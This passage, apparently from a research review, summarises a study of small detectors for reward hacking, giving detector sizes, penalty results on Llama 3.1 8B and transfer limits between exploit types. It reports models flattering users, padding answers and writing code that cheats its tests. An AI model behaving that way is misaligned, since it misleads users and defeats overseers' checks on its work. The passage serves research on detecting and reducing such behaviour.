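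The size the detector needed depended on the flaw. About 25 million parameters were enough to detect excessive length, and 35 million were enough for flattery. Detecting programs written to cheat their tests took 50 million, and increasing the size to 85 million added less than 2%. With 5 to 10 million, detection was weak for all three. This is one of the few direct measurements of how small a checking model can be, although most of the detector's ability comes from a reward model with billions of parameters.

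Beigi and colleagues used the detector during training to cut the reward for suspicious answers, so it was part of the training target and not a validator. The penalty lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate of flattery from 68% to 36% and its rate of cheating on programming tests from 57% to 18%. They did freeze the detector before the final policy began training, and a developer could instead leave it out of the reward and only monitor its output.

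A detector like this is limited by the kinds of exploit in its training examples. It transferred well between flattery and excessive length, ranking a good answer above an exploit about 76% of the time. Between either of those and cheating on tests, it did so only 55% to 62% of the time (guessing would give 50%). A small validator trained on human comparisons needs no examples of exploits, so it has some chance of catching a kind nobody has thought to look for.
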